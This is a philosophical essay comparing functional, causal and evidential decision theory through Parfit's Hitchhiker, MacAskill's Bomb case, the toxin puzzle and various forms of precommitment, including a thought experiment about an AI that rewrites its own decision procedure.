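The main argument for FDT is that its followers get more of what they want. Yudkowsky and Soares write that "Parfit's desert is stacked high with the corpses of such agents," referring to agents who would give in and take the extra $1,000. They add that even a defender of CDT should be glad to hear that a daughter they love follows FDT. They think it would be strange if parents had to hide the correct theory of rationality from their children.

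Gibbard and Harper in 1978, and Lewis in 1981, had already answered this kind of argument. They said that Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality, and that missing a prize reserved for irrational players doesn't count against a player's rationality. One can say the same of Parfit's Hitchhiker, since the driver leaves behind a hitchhiker who would refuse to pay, and does so before she has any choice to make.

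Yudkowsky and Soares agree that some problems are unfair. If a predictor rewarded people for always choosing the option that comes first in the alphabet, the winners would not have found the right theory. But Yudkowsky and Soares argue that Newcomb's predictor cares only what the player decides, not how. The hitchhiker case is even clearer, because the driver isn't punishing people for their theory. Yudkowsky's article on the case points out that the driver acts for understandable reasons, unlike the alien who usually plays the predictor. He wants his fare, and he would happily carry a follower of CDT who expected to feel guilty enough to pay. But Gibbard, Harper and Lewis can grant all this, because their reply requires only that paying is irrational, whatever theory leads to it.

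Yudkowsky and Soares call a problem fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in that problem. They know of no fair problem in which FDT loses to a rival, but admit they cannot yet define fairness formally. One difficulty is a game that punishes anyone who acts the same way as a copy of a particular FDT agent. That agent always loses, even though the game punishes her only for how she acts.

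Wolfgang Schwarz presses this point in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). A defender of CDT will say that Newcomb's problem isn't fair by this definition, because the payout also depends on what is already in the opaque box, which the player can't control. She could say the same about Parfit's Hitchhiker, because it is fair only if the driver's decision counts as depending on what the traveller does in town, which she denies.

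Schwarz also objects that success depends on whom one compares. He makes the point about blackmail and transparent boxes, but it also applies to Parfit's hitchhiker. If 1,000 payers and 1,000 refusers break down in the desert, about 990 payers reach town and end up with 999,000 each, while about 10 refusers reach it and end up with 1,000,000 each. The refusers do better among travellers who reach the cash machine, but the payers do far better among everyone who broke down. Schwarz accepts that selfish followers of FDT often do better on the second kind of comparison. He thinks a better test is how well people do in the problems they actually face, however they came to face them, though he concedes that he can't prove it.

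In one of Schwarz's cases, followers of FDT seem to do worse on either count. A man knows that having a child would make him miserable, and has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he would probably not exist, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. So FDT recommends having the child, while a follower of CDT stays childless and content. One commenter replied that the comparison is unequal, since a man whose father followed CDT does not owe his existence to FDT's recommendation. The example is still useful for comparison with the traveller. He accepts misery for the sake of an existence he already has, much as she pays for a ride she has already had, but few people would find his reasoning as attractive as hers.

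MacAskill thinks the whole argument confuses the question of which act is right with the question of which decision procedure it would be best to have. CDT answers the first. The claim that followers of FDT get more utility seems to be about the second, and the answer to that depends on the world. In a world that burned followers of FDT at the stake, it would be better to follow another theory. Demski makes the claim more exact by saying that an updateless agent gets the highest expected utility as calculated from the prior probabilities that define the problem. Defenders of CDT accept that this is true in Parfit's Hitchhiker, but they dispute whether a traveller who knows she is in town should still be guided by those probabilities.

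Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar complaint about CDT. Its defenders say that refusing "dominates" paying because, with everything else held fixed, it always leaves the traveller $1,000 better off. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that each theory has its own view of what to hold fixed, so dominance cannot be a neutral test. Utility achieved is not a neutral test either. The payers' survival is a good reason to want to be a payer, but it supports paying only if the traveller should judge her choice from her position at the roadside, before her rescue.

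### Supposing the impossible

FDT has a further problem that UDT's simple treatment of the hitchhiker avoids. A fixed procedure with a fixed input can have only one output. If the traveller's procedure leads her to pay, imagining that it leads her to refuse is like imagining that 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. FDT requires her to work out what else would be true in that case, and there is no agreed account of how to do so.

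Schwarz points out that when mathematicians suppose something false, they accept whatever follows from it, including contradictions. By that standard, if the procedure's output were "refuse", the driver would both leave her in the desert and take her to town. Her probabilities would also become incoherent, because the arithmetic she is still sure of rules out what she is supposing. MacAskill adds that there may be no fact about which algorithm a physical object is running. He describes a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign only when ours doesn't. It might be computing something different, or its makers might use the minus sign for positive numbers and leave negative ones unmarked.

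Yudkowsky and Soares admit that this is FDT's main drawback compared with CDT. Their formal rule takes the diagram of logical dependence as given, and they have no method for constructing it from observation. But they consider the difficulty technical rather than philosophical, because mathematicians reason comfortably about conjectures that may turn out to be contradictions, and ordinary people are fairly good at thinking about how others predict them. The comparison with mathematicians is weaker than it looks, because a mathematician working on a conjecture doesn't know whether it is false, while a traveller who has thought FDT through knows which of her two suppositions is impossible. Demski argues that CDT will face the same trouble when the agent is a computer program whose physical behaviour is a mathematical matter. Schwarz would answer that CDT only requires the agent to suppose a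 different act, which is possible.

The traveller can avoid the problem. Schwarz asks why FDT's followers don't simply suppose "I am the kind of agent who pays in this situation", which is an ordinary claim that might be true or false. Supposing this already implies that the driver expects payment. The objection therefore counts against FDT's way of reaching the payment but doesn't affect the updateless case for paying.

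### Bomb

MacAskill's best-known objection applies to UDT as well as FDT. In his example, you must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will slowly burn you to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor, long dead, put the bomb in Left if and only if she predicted that you would take Right, and she errs once in a trillion trillion cases. She left a note saying that she predicted Right. You are the last person in the universe, so nobody will learn what you did or predict you again.

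According to MacAskill, FDT recommends taking Left. If your procedure's output were "Left", the predictor would almost certainly have foreseen it and put no bomb in that box, so you would save $100. If your life is valued at $1,000,000, as in the desert case, a policy of taking Left even when you see a bomb has an expected cost of a million-trillionth of a dollar, while a policy of taking Right costs almost exactly $100.

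The predictor works by simulating you, but as one commenter noticed, MacAskill doesn't say whether the simulated chooser sees a bomb. If the simulated chooser sees an empty box, you can plan to take Left when it is empty and Right when it isn't, and updateless reasoning no longer leads you to take a box with a bomb in it. Schmied (2026), in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, stipulates that the predictor forecasts what you would do on seeing the bomb. Schmied accepts that FDT then recommends Left, but thinks taking Left is easier to understand as loyalty to a commitment than as a rational choice.

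MacAskill bases his objection on a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, which is that someone who is certain of each act's payoff should choose the act with the highest one. Demski rejects the principle for problems that include prior uncertainty. He compares a person who sees the bomb and complains about the policy to a gambler who took a bet at a trillion trillion to one in his favour, lost, and then called the bet irrational.

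The analogy represents the policy fairly, but a gambler who has lost can't take back his stake, while the person looking at the bomb can still pay $100 to avoid it. I know of no good argument for her to refuse that doesn't already assume she must choose as if she hadn't looked.

Guaranteed Payoffs also counts against paying the driver, since the traveller in town knows exactly what each choice will leave her with. Anyone who thinks she should pay therefore rejects the principle and needs another reason to take Right. Gauthier's later test provides one, because the traveller who pays is far better off than if she had never been willing to pay, while the person who burns is far worse off than if she had never been willing to take Left. Someone who kept only the commitments that pass this test would pay the driver and take Right, and staying alive would cost her $100.

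## Can a causal decision theorist escape by precommitting?

The traveller's simplest way out would be to decide, at the roadside, that she will pay. That decision would get her home, so even a purely selfish person seems to have good reason to make it. Parfit rejects this objection to his example because his narrator knows that he won't pay once he is home, and he cannot decide to do what he knows he will not do. If he can decide to pay, he must believe that he will stop being someone who never does what he thinks will be worse for himself. Parfit also assumes that he would believe this only if it were true. In that case he is already trustworthy, and the example no longer describes him.

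The argument assumes that the traveller knows herself well. If she is unsure what she will do in town, she can sincerely decide to pay, but that helps her with an accurate driver only if she would still act on that decision at the cash machine.

The toxin puzzle, which Gauthier used to defend keeping commitments, shows the difference between intending to do something and being bound to do it. You are offered a million dollars just for intending to drink a toxin that would make you ill, and you would receive the money before the time came to drink. Kavka (1983) argues in *The Toxin Puzzle* that you can't form the intention, because you can see that you will have no reason to drink when that time comes.

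Like the person in the toxin puzzle, the traveller foresees that she will have no reason to act when the time comes, but the driver cares whether she will pay, not just whether she now intends to. Someone who could intend to drink the toxin and then change his mind would keep the million, whereas an accurate driver would leave behind a traveller who was going to change her mind. She can also get the ride without intending to pay, by signing an irrevocable order at the roadside that makes her bank pay him on arrival. He would then be paid even if she later wanted to cancel the order.

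### What binding is worth

CDT recommends signing the order if the hitchhiker can do so before the driver decides, because signing causes him to expect payment. With the usual numbers, a payer expects 989,010 and a refuser 10,000, so the chance to bind herself is worth up to 979,010 to her. It would still be worth 79,390 if the driver could not see the order and were only an average judge of lies.

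The hitchhiker can bind herself without spending much. Suppose she has a watch that is worth more than $1,000 to her and very little to anyone else. She can leave it with the driver until she pays. In town, she would lose the watch if she refused to pay, so CDT recommends paying, and she gets the watch back.

She still makes a choice in town if she uses the watch, but not if she uses the bank order. Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, uses "binding" for the second kind of case, in which a person turns her future self into an automaton that carries out a plan. He is somewhat sympathetic to the idea that an ideally rational agent would have this ability. Such an agent would take only one box in Newcomb's problem if she had known about the problem before the prediction, but she would do so without deciding anything at that point. A defender of CDT can therefore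 accept that a rational traveller may end up paying and still deny that paying is ever the rational choice.

CDT recommends binding oneself to an act only when doing so would cause a better outcome, not merely when the act accompanies one. Yudkowsky and Soares contrast Newcomb's problem with the smoking lesion problem, in which smoking doesn't cause cancer, but a lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking. A follower of CDT would bind herself to take one box before the predictor makes a prediction, because this makes the million more likely. She would turn down an offer to bind herself not to smoke, because giving up smoking would leave her risk of cancer unchanged. Yudkowsky and Soares see this as evidence that a predictor differs from a lesion in a way that matters to choice. A causal decision theorist can agree, because binding herself early can still affect the prediction.

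### Does the possibility of binding excuse CDT?

Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne argued in 2004 that rational people who cannot bind themselves do badly in some situations. In one of their cases, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the last, and offers them to Eve one at a time. Each piece is worth its size to her, so the whole apple is worth 1, but if she takes infinitely many pieces she will be expelled from Eden, which is worth −10. Whatever she does about the others, taking any particular piece leaves her slightly better off, so she takes them all and ends up with −9. If she could bind herself to stop after some finite number, she would have most of the apple and stay in Eden. Arntzenius and his colleagues blame her inability to bind herself, not her rationality.

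Greene objects that a traveller who can bind herself faces a different decision problem. He defines a decision problem by the available acts, their possible outcomes, and the utilities and probabilities of those outcomes. In Parfit's story the available acts are paying and keeping the money. If the traveller can also bind herself beforehand, she has an extra choice, and CDT's good advice about that choice doesn't show that its advice in the original problem is good. The driver also doesn't punish people for being unable to bind themselves. Those left behind die because the driver expects them not to pay. A traveller charming enough to get a lift from anyone would also survive, but we wouldn't say that the others die for lack of charm.

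This is a good answer to the claim about what the traveller is being punished for, but it doesn't show that refusing is irrational. A person can do badly because she lacked a useful option, without having chosen badly among the options she had. Greene himself says that one could defend CDT by accepting that rationality is sometimes a liability.

Meacham (2009), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, makes a related criticism. He calls the idea behind the defence the Binding Principle. It says that counterintuitive results do not count against a theory if they arise only for agents who cannot bind themselves. He compares it with an earlier attempt to rescue CDT from problems in which settling on either option makes the other look better. Some defenders added the option of letting a chance device choose. Meacham replies that this changes the subject, because most of us have no suitable device and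 still want to know what to do. He rejects the appeal to binding for similar reasons.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to precommit to something, it should also be rational to behave predictably as though one had precommitted. Precommitting takes foresight and can use up resources, whereas a follower of FDT does what she would have precommitted to do without having to precommit. They add that the correct theory of rationality should endorse its own use, while CDT recommends that its followers stop using it for future problems of this kind. They report that some causal decision theorists, including Simon Burgess (2004) and James Joyce in a conversation in 2015, accept this and hold that it is rational to be inconsistent over time.

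Burgess and Joyce's position is less strange than it sounds, because signing the bank order causes the driver to stop, while paying him in town without having signed anything causes only a loss of $1,000. Someone who judges acts by their effects has a reason to treat the two differently, and that reason is the same at the roadside as in town. The argument from precommitment therefore needs the further premise that a rational person's later choices should fit the plan she would have made earlier. Parfit denies that premise in holding that it can be rational to make oneself act irrationally.

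### When it is too late to bind

So far, binding has worked because the driver makes up his mind after it happens. Suppose instead that he relies on a file that someone compiled last week, with forecasts that are right 99 times in 100 about who will pay, including those who will pay because they have bound themselves. The traveller has not heard his answer and now has the chance to sign the bank order. Let q be the probability, in her view, that the file lists her as a payer. Then

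- signing is worth 999,000q;
- not signing is worth 1,000,000q.

Signing now cannot change the file, so under CDT it costs her 1,000q and gains her nothing. CDT recommends neither signing nor paying. If she were certain that the file listed her as a payer, she would pay up to $1,000 to stop someone from binding her. EDT recommends signing, because a traveller who signs has good evidence that the file lists her as a payer. Under EDT, the expected value of signing is 989,010 and that of not signing is 10,000.

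The Binding Principle is an awkward defence of CDT. As Meacham points out, a follower of EDT who can bind herself escapes the transparent Newcomb problem by doing so before she looks into the boxes. A follower of CDT who can bind herself still loses in the ordinary Newcomb problem if the predictor made the prediction before the player was born. So if we excuse every failure that binding would prevent, we excuse EDT's failure in the transparent problem but not CDT's failure in this version of the ordinary one.

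The obvious remedy is to bind oneself early, before any predictor has gathered information. Schwarz discusses a proposal he attributes to the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn, that we should all bind ourselves to take one box even if we don't expect to meet Newcomb's predictor. He answers with a case he calls Newcomb's Revenge, in which a demon fills the opaque box only for people who would take both boxes in the original problem. Everyone takes both boxes in this game, but those who would take one in the original leave with $1,000 and the others leave with $1,001,000. Schwarz says we cannot tell which disposition is better without knowing which game is more common.

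In the desert, the counterpart would be a driver who gives free lifts only to people who would refuse to pay an ordinary driver. If he were right 99 times in 100, being a payer would lower a traveller's expected payoff with him by 980,000, almost exactly as much as it raises her expected payoff with the ordinary driver. Binding herself early to pay is therefore worthwhile if ordinary drivers are even slightly more common. They surely are, since a driver who wants money has a reason to favour payers, and it is hard to see why anyone would favour refusers. A reader of Schwarz's post similarly argued that people constantly judge character to decide whom to trust, while vengeful demons are rare.

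### An AI that rewrites itself

Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, consider a more powerful form of binding, in which an AI that follows CDT can rewrite its own decision procedure. Perhaps its designers could then leave it to correct the theory's mistakes. Suppose someone is about to copy the AI and make it play a prisoner's dilemma against the copy, in which mutual cooperation gives each 2 and mutual defection gives each 1. Before the copying, CDT recommends that the AI rewrite itself to cooperate, because this will cause both copies to cooperate. After the copying, CDT recommends against rewriting, because neither copy's rewriting affects the other.

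An AI that follows CDT at time t should rewrite itself to always do what would have been best, judged by causal effects from t onward. It will then do well in such problems if they begin after t, but will still do badly in those that began earlier. If it rewrote itself on Monday, it would pay a driver who examined it on Tuesday, but not one who relied on a file from Sunday. If that file was accurate, the second driver would probably leave it in the desert.

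Soares and Fallenstein's main example is "retro blackmail". A researcher has the original source code of a wealthy AI and can release a virus that will cost each of them $150 million unless the AI pays $100 million. The researcher will release it only if confident that the AI will pay. After the researcher obtains the code, but before the researcher decides whether to release the virus, the AI can rewrite itself so that it will never pay.

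An AI that takes this chance to rewrite itself to refuse payment would do better, since the researcher could foresee the refusal from the original code and would not release the virus. But CDT recommends against the rewrite, because the AI treats what the researcher concludes from the old code as independent of what it does now. If the virus is coming anyway, refusing to pay would turn a loss of $100 million into a loss of $150 million. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that an AI certain of being blackmailed would pay up to $49 million to avoid the rewrite.

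Rewriting itself before the researcher gets the code would not help the AI either, because the researcher will still read the original version, and the AI cannot change what that version would do. Ranking policies instead of acts is also not enough. Soares and Fallenstein find that an updateless version of CDT refuses an ordinary blackmailer who has predicted its response, but still pays the retro blackmailer. To refuse the retro blackmailer, the AI must treat its own choice and the choice that the researcher predicts from the old code as results of the same computation. The ordinary hitchhiker case did not require this logical dependence.

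This problem is more serious for software than for people. Anyone can keep an exact copy of a program's original code and use it to predict what the program will do, even years later. A file on a human traveller might show whether she repays her debts, but it won't contain a copy of her mind from before she resolved to become trustworthy.

### Changing what the traveller wants

Schwarz suggests keeping CDT and changing the agent's motives. If a player in a prisoner's dilemma against her twin cares about the twin's sentence as much as her own, CDT recommends staying silent. If a blackmail victim is proud enough to prefer ruin to giving in, CDT recommends refusing to pay, and a blackmailer who knows this will leave him alone. Schwarz says that to design a successful agent for a world like ours, he would build one that follows CDT and cares about other people.

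Whether the hitchhiker pays depends on her motive. Suppose she values each dollar the driver gains at w times a dollar of her own. By paying, she loses $1,000 and gains the equivalent of $1,000w, so she pays only if w is greater than 1. If she cares about him exactly as much as herself, w is 1 and she is indifferent. A desire to keep her word is more reliable. If she would rather lose $1,000 than break a promise, CDT recommends paying, regardless of what the driver would do with the money.

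Most people would probably get out of the desert this way, and they don't need a new decision theory to do it. But this doesn't settle what the purely selfish traveller should do, because it replaces her with someone with different motives. Schwarz also accepts that his caring agent would still take both boxes in the transparent Newcomb problem, where leaving the $1,000 helps nobody. He replies that such situations almost never arise.

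In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill proposes keeping both causal decision theory and the traveller's aims, but judging more than her acts. His "global CDT" evaluates acts, dispositions, rules and anything else by their expected effects. On this view, refusing to pay is the right act, although being someone who would pay is the right disposition to have. He doesn't think this makes anything both rational and irrational, because one verdict is about the act and the other is about the disposition.

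Global CDT fits the causal facts of the case well and is close in substance to Parfit's view, but an accurately predicted traveller cannot follow both its verdict on dispositions and its verdict on acts. If she has the right disposition and acts on it, she performs the wrong act. She would probably never reach town, though, if she were going to perform the right one. A utilitarian who thinks people do more good by keeping promises than by calculating faces the same conflict. MacAskill accepts this conflict, but it will dissatisfy anyone who wants a theory of rationality to give the traveller a single plan.

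Meacham gave up defending the standard theory and proposed "cohesive expected utility theory" instead. Schwarz groups it with FDT as a theory on which people should choose the acts that successful agents are disposed to choose, and Soares and Fallenstein compare it to Wei Dai's updateless proposal. On a view like this, the traveller doesn't need to sign a bank order, because it is enough that she would have signed one.

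### FDT as a theory of commitment

Commitment theory, the 2026 proposal that treats taking Left in Bomb as loyalty to a commitment, has the traveller pay without claiming that paying is rational. It recommends resolving, once and for all, to do whatever it would have been good to have precommitted to. In town, the traveller can admit that refusing would be best for her and pay anyway because of the resolution she made before her trip. The proposal compares this to telling yourself in the evening to get up early and then doing so when you don't feel like it.

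Whether a resolution can bind someone this firmly is a psychological question. Parfit's answer about deciding implies that a resolution can't bind a person who knows she will remain never self-denying. If a resolution can bind the traveller, and she can make it before the driver judges her, CDT recommends making it.

The scope of the resolution is harder to defend. CDT supports only part of it, although its advocate calls it good by definition. A resolution made today can influence tomorrow's driver, but not a file from last week or a predictor who died long ago. CDT therefore recommends a narrower resolution that covers only later predictions. Under that resolution, you should take Right in Bomb if the predictor made her forecast before you made the resolution. The advocate replies that this hardly matters for human beings, because nobody has predicted our earlier selves accurately enough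 to tell the two resolutions apart. That seems right, but it means that people gain almost nothing by adopting the wider resolution instead of the narrower one.

In a 2026 online discussion, a defender of CDT raised a related complaint about an example in which an employer avoids hiring followers of CDT because they would steal from the house. The example was supposed to show that one should follow FDT. The defender replied that deciding to follow FDT before the employer chooses is itself a way of binding oneself, and that it is unfair to allow this while ruling out every other way.

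This reply is correct as a response to advice about which theory to adopt. If the traveller can convert to FDT before the driver looks at her, CDT recommends that she do so, and she gets home. But the reply leaves open the comparison between people who already follow different theories when their cars break down. If neither can change in time, the follower of FDT gets a ride without having to bind herself, while the follower of CDT gets no ride.
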